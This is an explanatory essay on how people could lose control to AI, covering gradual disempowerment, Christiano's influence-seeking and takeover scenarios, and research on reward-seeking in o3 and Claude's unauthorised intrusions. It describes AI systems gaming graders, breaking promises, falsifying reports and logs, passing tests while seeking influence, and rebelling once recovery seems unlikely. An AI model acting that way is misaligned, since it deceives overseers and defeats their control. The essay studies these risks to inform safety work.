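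Suppose an ideology gains 3 percent more followers each year by recruitment but loses 5 percent because of the harm it does. It shrinks by 2 percent a year, and after a century it has 13 percent of its original following. If AI systems took over the recruiting and raised gains to 8 percent a year, the ideology would grow by 3 percent a year, even though it harmed each follower as much as before. After a century it would have about 19 times its original following. If AI systems could also run the economy and the army, a community that held the ideology might no longer fail in competition with its neighbours.

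AI could also change which ideas spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes showed a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. They see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that lasts because machines reproduce it easily. The harm was small, though, and people spread much of the material themselves because they found Sydney fascinating.

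Another danger is that AI systems could test millions of messages and keep the most persuasive ones before people had learned to resist the previous batch. Societies took decades to learn to distrust spam and to worry about the effects of social media.

### People as the paying audience

Davidson agrees that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI would remove this constraint. But he thinks Kulveit and colleagues give too little weight to the people who buy culture. AI may write most songs and films, but if people still own most of the wealth, companies will make what people want to pay for. People's preferences would also have some influence on culture that AI systems produce for one another, because people would prefer to deal with AI systems that were good for them.

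He also expects people to learn from each other's mistakes. They would see those who fell for addictive or manipulative products do badly and lose status, and they would imitate people who chose better and did well. An ideology that called for human extinction would have to overcome a strong instinct to stay alive. Davidson doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he acknowledges that AI might exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does.

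His reply works best for harms that people can see. Somebody who spends all day with a flattering chatbot may look lonely to friends, who then avoid the same mistake. But if most people held the same false belief, nobody would stand out as a warning. The reply also assumes that people keep their wealth, and that depends on the state.

### How a loss in one place could spread

The economy, the state and culture might correct one another, as when voters elect a government that breaks up a monopoly. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence can also work against people. Tobacco companies used their money to influence laws and public attitudes for decades. AI companies already have reasons to oppose regulation that would reduce their profits, and they could oppose it more effectively if they grew richer.

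A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If wages collapsed and the government paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people would have money to spend, but the government would gain economic power over them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. The tax could fund a generous income, but it would also move governments towards the kind of revenue that, according to the paper, makes them neglect their people. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have more control over what they read.

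Kulveit has compared his critics' replies to a shell game, in which the pea always seems to be under another shell. Each reply defends one system by assuming that another will keep serving people. When he argues that people could lose economic power, critics answer that the state will protect people's property. When he argues that the state could stop serving people, they point to people's wealth or to public opinion, and when he turns to culture, they again rely on people's wealth.

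The complaint is fair against arguments that treat each system separately. It doesn't prove that the whole arrangement would fail, since systems that support one another can be stable. Whether they are stable depends on how much of a loss in one area carries over to the next. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and a fraction *k* of each loss passes from the economy to the state, from the state to culture, and from culture back to the economy. After many rounds, the total economic loss approaches 10/(1 − *k*³).

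| Fraction of each loss passed on | Total economic loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 points |
| 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 37 points |
| 95% | 70 points |

If each system passed on half of its loss, the feedback would add little to the original loss. At 95 percent, it would multiply the original loss by seven, and at 100 percent the losses would never stop. Nobody has measured the real figure. Kulveit and colleagues add that the same incentives to use AI would act on all three systems at once, so there would be many initial losses instead of one. But people could use whatever they still controlled to recover what they had lost elsewhere.

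### Whether truthful AI advisers would help leaders agree

Davidson's strongest objection is about the few dozen people who control the dominant countries and the leading AI companies. If researchers solved alignment, each of these people could ask a truthful, superhumanly capable AI adviser where events were heading. If they learned that they would all lose power, they could agree to stop. Davidson finds it hard to see, concretely, how the presidents of America and China or the heads of AI companies would fail to do this when their own futures were at stake.

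David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve collective problems. He imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or each might try to be the first to make a binding threat so that the others had to give way. A government with a less capable diplomat might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually lose out. Duvenaud isn't certain, and thinks the answer depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

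Davidson expects leaders to face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that races alone gains 5 points that year, but both countries race in every later year. Racing first therefore gains a country 2 extra points at once and loses it 2 points in each later year. Holding back is in a country's interest if the chance of the contest continuing for another year is always at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If a single year's lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, there might be no later years in which to punish the country that raced first, and holding back would no longer be in a country's interest.

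Leaders would also have to know whether others were cheating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors have no comparable way to test an AI system for harmful behaviour before it occurs. Davidson himself says that one country's AI could check another's only by inspecting its code and training data, which the second country might not allow because it couldn't trust the inspector either.

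Leaders might not even want truthful advice. Davidson, making the best case he can for Kulveit's side, imagines companies selling AI systems that flatter their customers and governments choosing systems that justify what they already want to do. In this scenario, there might also be hundreds of powerful people to persuade rather than dozens. He finds the story coherent but unlikely, partly because people would insist on accuracy wherever they could check it and companies could keep truthful models for their own use.

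If only a few leaders mattered and they could verify one another's promises, Davidson would probably be right that they could save themselves. But an agreement between the heads of two governments and five companies could protect those seven people's power while everyone else lost theirs.

### What people already hand over to chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for early signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote Kulveit's paper. The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if that person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

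A conversation rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a user who copies Claude's messages word for word and sends them to a partner may or may not be happy with them later. A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

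| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

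Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Some users came to believe in conspiracies against them after Claude confirmed their suspicions. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are rough. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as close enough, which matters when severe cases are so rare. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they would have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it to Claude again.

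Sharma and colleagues measured the trend over time in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may bother to complain about them, so emotional conversations would make up more of the sample.

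Users gave conversations with disempowering potential more thumbs up than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. This fits the limit on Davidson's argument about the paying audience, since people who punish a product for harm they notice may still reward it for harm they miss.

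### How far this is from a loss of collective control

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way such individual effects could add up. Before AI systems replace people entirely, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' work reflected human values less well, important decisions would too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a mathematical model of a person who relies more on an AI adviser the more they use it, even though their goals never change. Neither paper measures whether citizens are losing influence over companies or governments. The rates from Claude can't show this either, because people could lose control of a ministry without anyone having a harmful conversation with a chatbot.

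AI already appears to be entering political and military work. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use chatbots to help write speeches. Fujimoto and Benz describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American military programme meant to gather information from every part of the armed forces and use AI to help commanders interpret it. The plan includes links to the command of nuclear weapons. Defence contractors have also built systems that assign tasks to drones and propose targets and attacks to soldiers.

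These examples show that governments want AI to help with important decisions, but not how many decisions officials already leave to it. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring the programme's progress. A 2024 study cited by Fujimoto and Benz gives a reason for caution about delegating more. Five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. But these were simulations with older models, and no commander had to decide whether to follow their advice.

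Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting a loss of collective control by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much popular culture they produce. High figures wouldn't show a loss of control if people could easily take the work back, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks whether delegation remains reversible in practice. An agency may keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but have nobody left who knows how to do the system's work. A tax office could test this by running without AI for a week and counting how many returns its staff process.

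## How AI systems could gain influence during training and deployment

A tax office could take its work back from AI systems fairly easily unless the systems resisted or misled officials so well that nobody saw a reason to. Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how ordinary machine learning could lead to either problem without any jump in the systems' abilities.

### When a measurable goal replaces the real one

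Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the answer is right. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, as institutions use it to pursue proxy goals, which are measurable targets that stand in for what people want. He expects human reasoning about the future to then lose influence to systems that are extremely good at hitting those targets.

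Law enforcement is one of his examples. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 70 percent of them. The police ask an AI system to reduce the number of reports.

| Plan | Burglaries | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| Better patrols | 800 | 70% | 560 |
| A longer, more confusing form | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

At first the system recommends better patrols, and burglaries and reports both fall by a fifth. Later it finds that a confusing report form reduces reports even more, though it prevents no burglaries. If the police can carry out only one plan, a system that favors the plan with the fewest reports will choose the form.

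Officials who notice this can simplify the form and start asking residents how safe they feel. The system might then improve the survey results by hiding police failures. Christiano thinks people could keep up with such problems for a while, but would eventually need AI to find the flaws in their measures, and would have to train that AI on something measurable too. In his account, law enforcement ends up suppressing complaints and coercing citizens while people report feeling safer.

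Police chiefs can manipulate crime figures without AI, and Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or the failings of human institutions. AI could make the problem worse by trying far more plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 improves the figures by misleading people undetected. A police chief who tries ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while a system that tries 100,000 is almost certain to. The system doesn't have to intend any deception, as long as it keeps the plans that improve the figures.

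Investors could lose control in a similar way. Christiano imagines them owning shares in ever more profitable companies and trying to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. They would be owners in name only, an outcome that worries Kulveit. This could happen simply because investors kept the advisers who made them feel most successful.

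There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and any country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The story is more convincing for goals that are harder to check. People would soon learn from insurance claims that burglaries hadn't fallen, but nobody has an equally good way to tell whether a new law made society better.

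### How training could select for influence-seeking

The police system in this example pursues the target that people gave it. Training might also produce systems with other aims, including some that seek influence, meaning that they act to gain or keep power, whatever their final goal. Machine learning tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that raise its score. Christiano points out that a model that wanted influence and understood its situation would also score well, because scoring well is how a model gets deployed. Its score would not distinguish it from a model that only wanted to do the job.

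Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce models that seek influence. He worries because many different aims would give a model a reason to seek it, while the aim its developers intend is much more specific. Some reassurance comes from the fact that training changes models gradually. A model might learn to do roughly the right thing while it was still too simple to gain anything by scheming, and later training would start from there.

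He doesn't think this settles the matter, because if the model's understanding of its goal was still imperfect when it became clever enough to scheme, making the model slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as improving its understanding would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

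Developers could test for influence-seeking, but an influence-seeking model would try to pass. Suppose 10 percent of candidate models seek influence and the rest are honest. Each test rejects 20 percent of the honest models, because their truthful answers sometimes look bad, but only 5 percent of the influence-seekers, because they tailor their answers to the test. After ten independent rounds, influence-seekers make up 38 percent of the remaining models. If each test rejected half the influence-seekers instead, they would make up about 0.1 percent.

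Testing helps only if the testers understand something that the models don't. Once models can outthink people, other AI systems will have to do the testing, and their training could make them seek influence too. In his workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and even to enforce laws and fight wars. He doesn't consider this bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could overthrow people, but people wait to give them that much power until there are good grounds to believe the systems won't try.

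### How a gradual build-up could end abruptly

Influence-seeking systems would behave well at first because that would gain them influence. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice so that more people consulted them. Christiano expects occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, or a police system that seizes resources when officials try to shut it down. People would deal with these cases, but if they handled the small failures very well, they might never see a medium-sized one that could prompt a stronger response.

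An AI system could suddenly stop cooperating even if its abilities and goals haven't changed. Suppose a system expects 10 units of influence if it keeps cooperating, 50 if it rebels and people can't recover, and none if it rebels and people do recover. Rebelling offers more expected influence once the chance that people can't recover exceeds 10/50, or 20 percent. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year as people hand over more work, the system cooperates for 20 years and then rebels. If a war temporarily adds 10 points in year 12, the chance reaches 22 percent and the system rebels that year.

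Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to begin during a period of unusual vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would misbehave in response to a local shock. Their behaviour would disrupt other systems, which would then operate in conditions unlike those in their training, and frightened people would make mistakes. He calls this a correlated automation failure. The systems would not have to agree on a plan, because one shock could change which actions best served each system's goals. Engineers can restore power after an ordinary blackout, but after this kind of failure people would still face many capable influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

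People could also lose control without any visible catastrophe. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated systems.

Gradual change can therefore end suddenly, but only if many important systems seek influence and a common shock affects them. If only a few sought influence, honest systems could help people contain them. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns how far aligned systems could match the methods of influence-seeking ones.

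### Critch's automated companies

Christiano's stories are about what individual AI systems learn to pursue. In a 2021 essay on what he called multipolar failure, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a loss of control that comes from how companies interact. In his scenario, companies adopt AI tools that help managers make more profitable decisions. The tools prove good enough to replace the managers, and eventually the chief executives. Companies that automate fully do best when they trade with one another, because none has to wait for a human to reply. Critch calls the resulting network a production web.

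The production web grows so fast and becomes so complicated that boards and regulators can't tell whether it still benefits people. By the time they are sure it doesn't, too much depends on it for them to shut it down. It gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until people can no longer survive.

No system in this story has to seek power or turn against its owner. If a government closed one of the companies, another would take over its customers and behave much the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the outcome stays the same whichever companies or machines take part. Removing influence-seekers would prevent Christiano's sudden catastrophe, but not the production web. Critch therefore wants rules for interactions among many AI systems and institutions, as well as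 research on making each system do what its user wants.

Critch's account is closer to Christiano's story about proxy goals, because profit and production stand in for what people want. It also resembles Kulveit and colleagues' later account of economies that stop serving people. Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues also applies to Critch's story, because the owners of automated companies need water and oxygen and could use aligned AI to help them agree on limits. Critch's story is more convincing with thousands of companies in dozens of countries than with five companies, because so many owners would struggle to enforce an agreement.

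### Models that try to please their grader

Developers increasingly have to judge AI systems by results because they don't have time to check how the systems made each decision. Christiano's talk describes how this could lead to a takeover even if the systems care only about their scores. A system might start by flattering the people who score it. It might then write code that fools their tests, create false logs to hide errors, or tamper with a server so that nobody can investigate afterwards. In the extreme case, it might take control from people altogether so that they can never lower its score.

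Christiano didn't expect systems to go through these stages one by one, because people would catch and punish many half-measures. He said it was unclear whether that punishment would teach a system not to misbehave or to misbehave only when nobody would find out. He thought that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied o3, an older OpenAI model, at four stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards.

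Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that aims for the grader's approval and one that aims to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs about what the grader and users preferred. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

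For each of the four stages, they trained 36 such copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They then gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task. On average, later versions sided more with the grader. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little between stages.

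They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
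|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise in about 87 percent of cases before it read any of the invented documents, so believing that the grader wanted finished tasks didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it far more honest, even though the same documents suggested that OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

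The method also worked fairly well on models that the researchers had trained to have known aims. It usually identified the right authority, though it was less reliable for a model trained to please users. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two other models trained to cheat on coding tests. This training made the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b much more sensitive to the grader, raising the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

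These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* make a model more reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about how often it does, because the trend comes from a single training run without safety training and most tasks were short pieces of programming. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The original researchers had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean the invented documents hadn't worked properly. The failed replication therefore doesn't refute their results, but it is a reason not to assume every model changes as o3 did.

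Reward-seeking also differs from influence-seeking. A model might seek a high score for its own sake, or so that developers leave its other aims alone and give it more to do. Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish the two, because both models would follow the grader for as long as they were being graded. The first would resemble the police system that pursues good figures, while the second would fit Christiano's story of systems that cooperate until they no longer have to.

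### Why varied training might not help

Developers usually deal with a bad habit by training a model on more varied tasks, including some where the habit leads to a low score. This might not cure reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants does well on every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

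Training an AI system on varied tasks could favour the habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training exercises. If they all involve the same kind of task, a narrow trick can earn a reward 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can earn a reward only ten times, but working out what the grader wants can still earn one 1,000 times. Variety could also favour honestly trying to do what users want, since that is useful on every task too, but seeking reward has the advantage wherever the grader makes mistakes.

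Samyani and Jozdien (2026) found in *Beneficial Trait RL* that reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour. Following an earlier OpenAI experiment, they rewarded a small open model for traits such as truthfulness. It then did better on other alignment tests and was harder to talk into adopting a harmful persona. Results were much weaker with other models, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve. Better scores don't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that acts to please its graders would also do well on tests of truthfulness.

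### Why the risk was still low in mid-2026

AI systems have already taken serious actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's partner had told the models they were in a simulation but accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models ignored signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but didn't try to hide what they did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

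This looks more like single-minded pursuit of a target than a bid for influence. Reckless behaviour is also easier to find in transcripts than a long-term plan would be, so the search is better evidence about recklessness than about patient scheming.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It says that severe misalignment affecting everything a model did was very unlikely to exist without Anthropic's knowledge. If it did exist, Anthropic thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies heavily on the models being well aligned or not very capable of causing harm secretly.

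In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report, so they might have missed evidence in either direction.

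If METR is right, the low risk is probably temporary. Alignment training could keep working as models improve, but their limited ability lowers the risk only while it lasts. Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 less than three weeks after the review came out.

Some people who know these models well are more positive about their alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. That fits Christiano's point that gradual training may keep models close to what developers want, at least until scheming benefits them. Alignment is hard to check from test results alone because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment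 tests.

### Whether AI could stay partly misaligned

In the story about proxy goals, AI systems remain somewhat misaligned for years without plotting against anyone. Davidson doubts this would last, because people would set millions of superhuman AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those systems were aligned enough to make real progress, they would help build better-aligned successors, which would make still more progress. If they were too misaligned to help, they might sabotage the research, and the danger would then be power-seeking AI rather than slow drift.

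Suppose each generation of AI systems trains the next. If each has 80 percent as many flaws as the one before, the number of flaws falls to about 11 percent of the original after ten generations. If each has 120 percent as many, the number grows to about six times the original. It stays roughly the same only if the percentage is close to 100, and Davidson sees no strong reason to expect that.

Competition might lead companies to release flawed AI systems. A company that found a way to reduce flaws by a fifth might use it to release a riskier model sooner, instead of a safer one. Customers would tolerate some flaws if the product was cheap and useful, much as they tolerate errors in other software. Davidson similarly notes that people might learn how to make AI systems truthful or loyal to human interests and still choose not to.

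If developers judge AI systems that do alignment research by how well the next model does on alignment tests, those systems could raise the scores without making the model better aligned. Davidson considers a case where the AI systems don't care about solving alignment but don't hide anything either. He thinks people would probably notice the problem and could then try to fix it, though he isn't certain they would succeed.

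His argument is a good reason to doubt that a slow decline through mild misalignment could last for many decades. It is much less reassuring about influence-seeking systems, because they could pretend to help with alignment research while making sure it failed.

### Christiano's forecast in 2026

Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within three years. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he serves on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives rough personal estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control: 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Together they imply a risk of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years. In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that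 there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If his estimate had not changed since September, he meant a risk of about 15 percent.

The cause he fears is much the same as in 2019. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents suggest that the danger is no longer just theoretical.

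Christiano's expectations about how quickly and where people might lose control have changed more. The 2019 essay described people losing control over a period of years, as AI systems spread through companies, police forces and armies. It also said that in a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. He now worries mainly about this faster case. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Six months of fully automated research might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes that this would produce superintelligence, and that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of it. The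 period in which people grow richer while their institutions slowly stop serving them might last months instead of years, or never happen.

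## Whether people with aligned AI could keep their share of the future

If some AI systems escaped human control but others stayed aligned, people could try to keep most of their influence by having their own AI do whatever worked for the unaligned systems. In a 2019 essay, Christiano used the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the claim that this would work, and he listed eleven ways the assumption might fail. In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith asked whether good values could lose even if researchers had solved alignment.

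### The argument from symmetry

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. We can divide the people into 99 groups that each control 1 percent and have aligned AI as capable as the unaligned AI. All 100 parties then have the same resources and abilities, so none has a better chance than any other. If they compete for a fixed total of influence, each can expect 1 percent of it, and people as a whole can expect 99 percent.

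Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is easiest to accept when the strategy is making money, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account.

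Under the strategy-stealing assumption, each side could use the other's strategy without having to see it first. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain symmetrical games can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same method. One reader objected that a gunfighter who sees an equally fast opponent draw learns too late that the winning strategy is to shoot first. That is a good argument against waiting to copy an opponent, but the assumption requires only that either gunfighter could have drawn first.

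The argument has four conditions:

- Each group of people is as capable as an unaligned AI with the same resources.
- The total is fixed, so nobody gains by gambling with it or destroying part of it.
- Resources are flexible, and people put as much of what they have into long-run influence as the AI does.
- Neither side can make threats that the other can't.

### What Taylor proved

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor supplied the mathematics in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her games, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The games are symmetric, so players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Taylor proved that a coalition containing at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. This holds whatever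 the unknown facts about the world turn out to be. For example, a coalition of 99 percent of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99 percent.

To prove this, she divides the coalition into *k* − 1 groups, each the same size as the opposition. Each group independently chooses its actions by the opposition's method, including any random choices. The opposition and the *k* − 1 groups are then all in the same position and expect the same share, so the opposition can't expect more than 1/*k*. The groups don't have to coordinate, which helps because a large coalition is easier to spy on than a small one.

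Smaller majorities get a weaker guarantee. A coalition with 60 percent of the players can be sure of only half the total, as in a game suggested by one of Taylor's readers. Five players have $2 each and choose red or blue. Each player in the larger group then pays $1 to each player in the smaller group. Two of the players are allies and always choose different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, so that three players pay $2 each and two receive $3 each. The allies finish with $5 between them, and so do the other three.

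The argument gives minorities no useful guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, only players who choose the same option as the majority receive anything. If a majority coalition secretly picks one of 100 options at random, an outsider has a 1 percent chance of matching it. The argument therefore helps people only if the aligned side holds most of the resources at the start. One reader of Christiano's essay wondered how the aligned side would ever come to hold 99 percent of resources and unaligned AI only 1 percent. If developers released their systems without solving alignment, unaligned AI would probably hold most of the resources.

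Taylor also acknowledged that good strategies depend on circumstances. A plan for getting rich from an oil field is no use to somebody who owns a forest, so people would have to copy the AI's general method of turning its circumstances into a plan. She left open how they could do that.

### When people's AI is less capable

Christiano considers misalignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If developers can build very capable AI but can't choose its aims, building it is a good plan only for people who happen to share those aims. For example, if every highly capable AI aimed to fill the universe with paperclips, only people who wanted paperclips would benefit from building one.

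*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares people to a hedge fund that owns 90 percent of all wealth and expects to keep it by doing what its competitors do. The fund might fail because its competitors hide their methods, or because it can't carry out the same trades. Aligned AI might likewise be unable to copy unaligned AI's methods if it had to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that people who control a defensive AI are legally liable for what it does. An unaligned AI could attack from hacked computers in twenty countries, while the AI trying to stop it might need a court's permission in each one. Governments could grant emergency powers in advance, but that would authorize an AI to break into computers around the world.

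Unaligned systems might also cooperate better than people. If their goals are easy to write down, they can agree on an exact compromise and act together. People who are unsure what they want have to set up some kind of government and keep arguing. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because he thinks people have reasonable ways to share control of flexible resources.

He sees similar difficulties in institutions and persuasion. Large organizations that chase short-term measures might be more effective than others, and so gain influence whatever their members want. People might also be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values, even if both sides have equally capable AI.

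### Threats that only one side can make

People need food and clean air, and AI systems don't. An AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people would have no equivalent threat. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers this a serious flaw in the assumption. Unaligned AI could cause wars, pandemics and food shortages, or even remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and it would suffer much less than people would. Christiano notes that machines could also be vulnerable in ways people aren't, since they depend on complex infrastructure. But aligned AI would need power stations and chip factories too, so destroying them would hurt both sides.

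People's minds are another weak point. If an AI does whatever a person wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would want to live like that.

A small group could also bargain with a threat. In Christiano's example, 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50 percent. If it refuses, it keeps 99 percent if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it is real. Refusing is therefore better only if the chance that the threat is real is below about 49 percent. The majority can't copy this strategy because it has far more to lose. But the minority would also lose everything by carrying out its threat, so the threat is most believable from someone who doesn't much care whether the world survives.

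An attacker might strike without making threats first. One reader argued that with present technology, a group with 0.25 percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of defeating everyone else, because attack is much easier than defence. The majority might not know that the group existed, so it couldn't strike first. Nobody can test the figure, but a small group clearly has the advantage of being able to hide, which 99 percent of the world can't do.

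### Resources spent on other things

People care about much more than the distant future. If an AI with 1 percent of resources uses its whole share to gain long-run influence and people use only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time loss. People who save everything can keep pace with the AI from then on, and only those who spend instead lose their influence. A majority could also recover some of the lost influence by taxing savings.

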